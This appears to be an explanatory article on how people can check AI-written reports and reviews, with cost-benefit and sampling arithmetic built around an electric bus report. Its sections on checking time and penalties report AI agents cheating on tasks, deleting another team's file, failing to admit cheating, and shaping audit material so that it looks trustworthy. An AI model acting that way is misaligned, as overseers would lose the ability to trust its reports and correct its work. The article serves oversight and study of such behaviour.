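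*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 99,277 journal articles that British universities had submitted to a national assessment of research quality. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini) scored each article from its title and abstract. In many fields, their scores correlated more strongly with the length and complexity of the abstract than experts' scores did. In clinical medicine, for example, the correlation with a standard measure of reading difficulty was 0.33 for ChatGPT's scores and 0.12 for experts' scores.

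The expert scores in this study are rough because the assessment published scores only for whole departments. The researchers gave each article its department's average, which would weaken any correlation. For clinical medicine, they used scores for 500 individual articles, but these were Thelwall's own estimates. The study also can't show that complexity caused the higher scores. Still, earlier work that Kousha and Thelwall cite found that ChatGPT's scores matched experts' better when it was given only the title and abstract than when it was given the whole paper. A reviewer who was checking the research should do better with more of it to read.

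A preference for complex prose would be especially unhelpful with AI-assisted papers, since Kusumegi and colleagues found that the more complex ones did worse.

The models in Kousha and Thelwall's study are old, but the three AI reviewers in the table above date from 2026 and still favoured AI-written papers. Neither study tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so the preference may have weakened since. AI reviewers seem able to ignore some irrelevant features. In Alharbi's experiment, adding a famous or an obscure university to a paper made no difference to its score. But the two models tested gave average scores of at least 7 out of 10 even to papers that human reviewers had rated 3.4, so their scores were a poor measure of quality.

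### Judging what is worth doing

A paper can be free of errors and still not be worth reading. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. An AI system wrote all the proposals, so neither one in a pair had the advantage of a human author's style. One proposal was to measure whether an AI system can evade a monitoring program more easily after observing how the program behaves.

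Ten safety researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had rated at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' ratings agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). Guessing would agree on 46 on average, and on 55 or more about one time in twenty. The other models, including later ones such as Opus 5, were no better than chance.

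Models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this.

The labels are opinions, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have worked, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could sometimes have been right. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so the 77% figure applies to unusually clear cases. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

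AI does much better when it can try something and see the result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data. Each participant proposed experiments, a separate AI agent ran them, and the participant used the results to plan the next experiment. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time to match the best expert on each problem (a factor of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems where a program can quickly score any solution, and an editor deciding whether a paper matters has no such score.

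The gap between presentation and worth also appears in AI-written research proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models propose research using literature available in 2025. In blind comparisons, experts judged some of the proposals against papers that people published in 2026. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely the experts thought they were to succeed. Someone choosing between proposals by how well they read would therefore be relying on the feature that distinguishes them least.

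### Why several checkers can miss the same error

Since a single checker misses errors, an overseer might use several. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a report contains a serious error, and a checker catches 71% of such errors and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a serious error falls to about 7%. If a second checker with the same accuracy also finds nothing, and it misses errors independently of the first, the chance falls to 2%. If the second checker misses exactly the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 7%.

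Litvak's systems were somewhere in between. If the eleven systems on his leaderboard had missed errors independently, the chance that they would all miss a given error is the product of their miss rates:

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × … × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

Pooling different systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93 out of 100, while running the same model three times found no additional errors. The pooled systems still missed seven, when they were expected to miss almost none.

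Models from different companies can share blind spots because their developers train them on much of the same public text and on similar kinds of human ratings. Li and colleagues suspect that all three of their reviewers marked down papers about failures because models are trained to give positive responses. Models also share blind spots when they receive the same document. If eleven systems see only the final paper, none of them sees the sentence that Litvak deleted. His results can't distinguish between these causes, and some errors may be hard for any reader to notice.

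An AI checker can still favour AI-written papers when a different company made the model that wrote them. DeepSeek's models wrote the AI papers in Li and colleagues' study, yet GPT-5.5 favoured those papers by 0.33 points, about twice as much as DeepSeek's own reviewer did. Averaging the three reviewers' scores wouldn't have removed the bias, because all three favoured the AI papers.

An overseer choosing several checkers should consider which errors each one catches that the others miss. Refine.ink caught fewer errors than several cheaper systems, but it caught more of the errors missed by the best model than any other system did. A checker with a lower score can therefore be a better second choice than one that scores nearly as high as the first but finds the same errors.

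Counting only the errors that most checkers report would also be a mistake. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 reviews that identified the contradiction, and the other five models together wrote ten. A majority vote would have discarded nearly all of these findings. It is better to collect every reported error and ask for evidence that a person can verify, such as the two sentences that contradict each other.

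Checkers are also less likely to miss the same things if they do different work. One could read the report, another could rerun the analysis from the original data, and a third could trace the numbers to their source files. To catch omissions, an overseer could give a checker a list of what a sound report should contain, including a statement that the authors reported all their measures, and have it find the passage for each item. Litvak didn't test this, but it resembles naming the figure in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because the checker is told what to look for.

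## How an overseer can divide limited checking time

AI checkers produce lists of possible errors, but a person still has to decide which ones to follow up. Suppose a city asks an AI agent whether to replace forty diesel buses with electric ones. The agent recommends buying the electric buses and delivers a 30-page report with 120 factual claims, 80 references and the code for its cost calculation. Checking every claim against its source would take 20 hours at ten minutes each, but the overseer has only four hours and has to leave most of the claims unchecked.

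### When a check pays

A check is worth making if it saves more than it costs on average:

chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × cost of a missed error > cost of checking

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies this to a short brief with figures from three companies' financial filings. A full check requires nine lookups of 3 minutes each, or 27 minutes. A wrong figure that reaches the client results in a loss of ten hours, or 600 minutes. If a full check catches every error, it saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%.

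Suppose each claim in the bus report has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the buses use far more electricity in winter than the report states, the city might lose the equivalent of 1,000 hours of work, so a 15-minute check that would catch this error saves 50 hours on average. The report also gives the year the bus depot opened. A mistake there might waste half an hour, so a three-minute check saves only a minute and a half on average and isn't worth making just to catch that mistake. With 1,000 hours at stake, the overseer should also ask for more than four hours of checking time.

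An overseer can catch some errors by checking only part of a document. Lijo gave an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, briefs that each contained one wrong figure, and fixed the number of lookups it could make. With 0, 1, 3 and 9 lookups, it caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the errors. These percentages are rough because each comes from 25 briefs. The first lookup caught nearly four times as many errors as the average later one, because the reviewer picked the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by chance.

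When the reviewer knew the true error rate and could choose how much to check, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, which wasted some of its time. At an error rate of 5%, a full check takes 27 minutes and saves 30 on average, a net gain of 3 minutes. A single lookup takes 3 minutes and saves 0.05 × 0.32 × 600 = 9.6 on average, a net gain of 6.6 minutes.

Lijo also works out when a checker who can search for any length of time should stop. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, and dealing with a missed error takes 590 minutes more than fixing it during the check. The checker should stop when the chance that the draft still contains an error has fallen to 0.85%, because another minute of searching then has a 0.17% chance of finding it and so saves only one minute on average (0.17% × 590). Reaching that point takes about 11.5 minutes if 8.5% of drafts contain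 an error, and 3.5 minutes if 1.7% do.

In this model, as an AI system becomes more accurate, the overseer spends less time checking but lets just as many errors through, until the system is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time. The experiment couldn't test this prediction because nine lookups caught every error.

### How much the starting estimate matters

The rule requires an estimate of how often the AI system is wrong, and a bad estimate can lead to large losses. In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. No wrong figures got through when the reviewer knew the true rate. By the values in its instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of losses.

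Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer was one AI model following stated prices, so people might behave differently. But Lijo's model also suggests that overseers should lean towards distrust. With the same five-minute search time, an overseer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, while one who believes they are ten times more common loses about 7.

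The right starting estimate depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one security company's safety tests, includes how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. The table applies Lijo's ten-hour loss to five of the December 2026 rates.

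| Model | Runs with cheating | Average loss per run if cheating costs ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 25 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 48 minutes |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 305 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 377 minutes |

If a 27-minute check caught all cheating, it would be worth the time for the last three models but not for the first. The result for Claude Opus 5.5 is uncertain because its confidence interval, 1.2% to 7.8%, includes the 4.5% threshold.

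These rates are only a starting point, because an agent can write a false claim without cheating, and cheating depends on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much narrower range when it tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. The models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to 茄子 (2026) in *最新安全评估报告*. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself.

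The city's overseer should therefore replace the published rate with their own record once they have one. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 4.5% of a system's drafts contain an error, they would need to check about 67 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. The system that drafted Lijo's briefs made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, so skipping the review would have been reasonable there.

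### Sampling the claims that matter less

Suppose the recommendation to buy electric buses depends on six of the 120 claims. The other 114 are mostly minor details, such as the year the depot opened, and few are worth checking for their own sake. But checking a random sample of them shows how carefully the agent worked on the rest.

If a share *p* of a report's claims are false, the chance that *n* random checks meet at least one is:

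chance of meeting a false claim = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 10% of claims are false, 22 checks have about a 90% chance of including at least one false claim. If 1% are false, it takes about 300 checks to have a 95% chance of including one. The formula assumes a very long report, but the bus report has only 114 claims. If 11 of them are false, 22 checks have a 92% chance of including at least one. If 1% are false, that is about one claim, and the overseer would have to check 109 of the 114 for a 95% chance of finding it.

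Sampling therefore can't rule out a single decisive error. If one of the 114 claims is false, 22 checks find it only 19% of the time. The overseer therefore has to check every claim that could reverse the recommendation. Even for the rest, a clean sample is only modest reassurance. If 13 of the 114 claims were false, the overseer would still have about a 5% chance of drawing a sample with no false claims.

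Padding a report makes a partial check less informative. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how much a reader should trust a report that passes such a check. Suppose half of all reports are sound, the other half contain two false claims each, and the reader checks five claims at random. If a report has ten claims, passing raises the chance that it is sound to 82%. If it has 80 claims, passing raises the chance to only 53%, and the reader would have to check 40 of them to reach 80%. An agent can therefore make a bad report more likely to pass by adding true but unimportant claims. Limiting the report's length helps prevent this.

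The overseer has to pick which claims to check, because an agent could offer the ones with the best sources. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, warn that an AI system can shape the material for its own audit so that it looks trustworthy. The overseer also can't safely rely on asking the agent where it cut corners. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models didn't reliably admit cheating when asked, and that they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

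AI systems can also be bad at choosing at random, as the AI examiner at New York University was, so the overseer should number the claims and draw the sample with a random number generator. The overseer should do this after the report arrives, because an agent that had the sample in advance could work more carefully on those claims than on the rest.

### Testing the checker with planted errors

The sampling arithmetic assumes that a checker recognizes every false claim they look at. Someone can plant errors and measure how often the checker catches them, as Litvak did for AI reviewers.

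In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this with twelve experts who rated teaching videos. The experts first scored each video on their own, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons and rated how much they agreed. The researchers had changed 26 of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

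The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. The planted scores seem to have done little harm, because the experts had already formed their own judgments and seldom changed their ratings after seeing the AI's.

Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, so someone comparing a claim with its source should do better than 44%. But even moderate carelessness makes a sample much less likely to reveal a false claim. If 10% of claims are false and the overseer notices only 44% of the false ones they check, 22 checks will find at least one 63% of the time, compared with 90% if they noticed every false claim they checked.

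An overseer can also use planted errors to estimate roughly how many real errors remain. Suppose a colleague inserts ten errors into an old report, and the overseer finds six of them as well as nine real ones. If the real errors were equally easy to find, the overseer found about 60% of those too, so the report had about 15 real errors and about six remain. This estimate is very rough because finding six out of ten is consistent with a true catch rate from 26% to 88%, so it helps to combine the results of several tests.

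The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the agent makes. Lijo's reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures that came from another company's filing, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. A colleague who planted only the easy kind would greatly overestimate how many errors the reviewer catches. The colleague should keep a list of the planted errors so that nobody uses a report that still contains them.

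### Four hours with the bus report

The overseer could divide the 240 minutes like this:

| Step | Minutes | What rests on evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | 45 | How often the tools miss errors or raise false alarms | Running them first |
| Six decisive claims | 90 | Some evidence that targeted checks catch more | Which six claims matter |
| Random sample of 22 claims | 66 | The sampling arithmetic | How many false claims are too many |
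| Independent rerun | 30 | Different systems catch different errors | Whether the rerun is independent enough |
| Decision | 9 | How often each rule rejects good and bad reports | The cost of a wrong decision |

The number of minutes for each step is also a judgement, and the overseer should change it to suit the report.

The overseer can start the automatic checks in about five minutes. One program looks up the 80 references, another reruns the code, and a third traces the report's numbers to the result files. The overseer then has to review what they flag. In Badalova and Mayr's test, the reference checker flagged about half of the sound references. At that rate it would flag around 40 of the 80, and searching for their titles would take about 40 minutes. If the code doesn't run at all, the overseer can send the report back and still have most of the four hours left.

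*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends exact rules for questions they can settle, AI judges for questions that need interpretation, and a person for the final verdict. The order is sensible, but Jarmak notes that it comes from one practitioner's account and that nobody has independently measured its effect.

The overseer can find the decisive claims by changing numbers in the agent's code and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Suppose the report assumes a battery lasts twelve years. If changing that to eight makes diesel cheaper, battery life is decisive. If doubling the price of tyres doesn't change the recommendation, the overseer can leave that claim to the random sample. Jarmak similarly advises starting with the claims that would matter if they were wrong and asking what could disprove each one.

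The source for the battery claim might be the manufacturer's warranty. The overseer has 15 minutes to find it, read the relevant passage and decide whether it applies to buses in a cold city. Someone who knows buses should choose the six claims, because the code can show which numbers matter but not which costs the agent left out.

Some evidence supports concentrating on selected cases. Jarmak cites a 2025 study by Kale and colleagues of AI agents that misbehaved covertly. In that study, sending selected cases to people caught about 15% more of the misbehaviour than overseeing everything equally, at the same rate of false alarms. Lijo's result for a single lookup is consistent with this, but neither study involved a person checking a long report.

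The 22 checks in the random sample take 66 minutes at three minutes each. Three minutes is realistic only if the agent has quoted the passage it relied on for every claim, so the overseer should ask for these quotations when assigning the work. For each check, the overseer opens the source and confirms that the quoted passage is there and supports the claim.

For the independent rerun, the overseer gives a different AI system the question and the raw data, but not the report or its code, and asks it to calculate the cost of both kinds of bus. Rerunning the agent's own code would only repeat its mistakes. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) concludes that another AI verifier is useful only if it adds information the earlier ones lacked.

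Suppose the agent's total has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the second system would match a correct total 90% of the time. If the second system would match a wrong total only 5% of the time, agreement between the two reduces the chance of an error to 0.6%. If the systems are so similar that the second would match a wrong total half the time, agreement reduces the chance only to 5.8%.

The rerun can also reveal omissions. If the second system includes the cost of depot chargers and the report doesn't mention them, the overseer has found an error that would not appear in any sample of the report's claims.

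An overseer who reads the recommendation first may struggle to judge these results fairly. Jarmak cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which 199 people used AI advice. Steps that made people think before accepting an answer reduced overreliance, while explanations from the AI didn't. People liked the most effective steps least. Before opening the report, the overseer could write down a rough estimate of an electric bus's running costs.

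### When to reject the whole report

Suppose two of the 22 randomly sampled claims turn out to be false. If the 92 unchecked claims are false at the same rate, about eight of them are false too. The overseer should therefore send the whole report back instead of correcting only the two.

It is best to set the limit before looking at the sample, because it's tempting to excuse a mistake in a report that otherwise looks good. The table compares two possible rules, assuming the overseer notices every false claim in the sample.

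| Rule | Rejects a report with 2 false claims among the 114 | Rejects a report with 11 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reject after one false claim | 35% | 92% |
| Reject after two false claims | 4% | 67% |

The stricter rule suits an AI agent because the agent can redo a rejected report overnight, and the overseer mainly loses the time needed to check the new version. The rule might be too harsh for a human consultant, because a third of fairly good reports would go back for weeks of extra work. The overseer should draw a fresh sample from each new version, because the agent may have corrected only the claims that failed the last check. Repeated attempts also give a bad report more chances to pass, so after two or three failures it makes sense to change the agent or do the work another way.

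How sure the overseer should be before accepting a report depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak give the rule:

minimum chance that the report is sound = loss from accepting a bad report ÷ (loss from accepting a bad report + gain from accepting a sound one)

If accepting a sound report would save the city 100 hours and accepting a bad one would lose it 900, the overseer should accept only if the report has at least a 90% chance of being sound. Suppose the report either is sound or has 11 false claims, and both seem equally likely before checking. If the overseer samples 22 claims and finds none false, the chance that the report is sound rises to 92%, just enough to accept it. If a bad report would instead have a single false claim that reverses the recommendation, the same result raises the chance to only 55%.

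The other steps need limits too. The overseer should reject the recommendation if a decisive claim fails, even if the rest of the report is perfect, or if a rerun favours diesel and the overseer can't find out why the two calculations differ. One fabricated reference is a reason to distrust the agent's other sources. A strict overseer might reject the whole report at once, while a more lenient one might double the random sample.

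### Why penalties don't deter a model

When a conference withdraws a paper for citing nonexistent works, the author and others who hear about it have a reason to check their references next time. Rejecting the bus report doesn't change the model behind the agent, so the agent will write its next report much as it would have anyway, unless someone adds the rejection to its instructions, memory or training.

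Threats in the instructions can still change what a model does. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with different instructions. The strictest version, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The warning and the list appeared together, so the threat may have added little to the clearer rules. An overseer should include such rules, since they take no effort, but shouldn't check less because of them.

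Penalties have a more lasting effect when they reach the developer. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. If customers stop using a model that cheats, its developer has a reason to train the next one differently. But training can penalise only detected cheating, so it could also produce a model whose cheating is harder to notice.

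A single city has little influence over a developer, but the person overseeing the city's AI agent can switch to a model with a better record or stop the agent from editing the files used to check its work. Either step reduces the risk in the next report, even though neither works as an incentive for more careful work.
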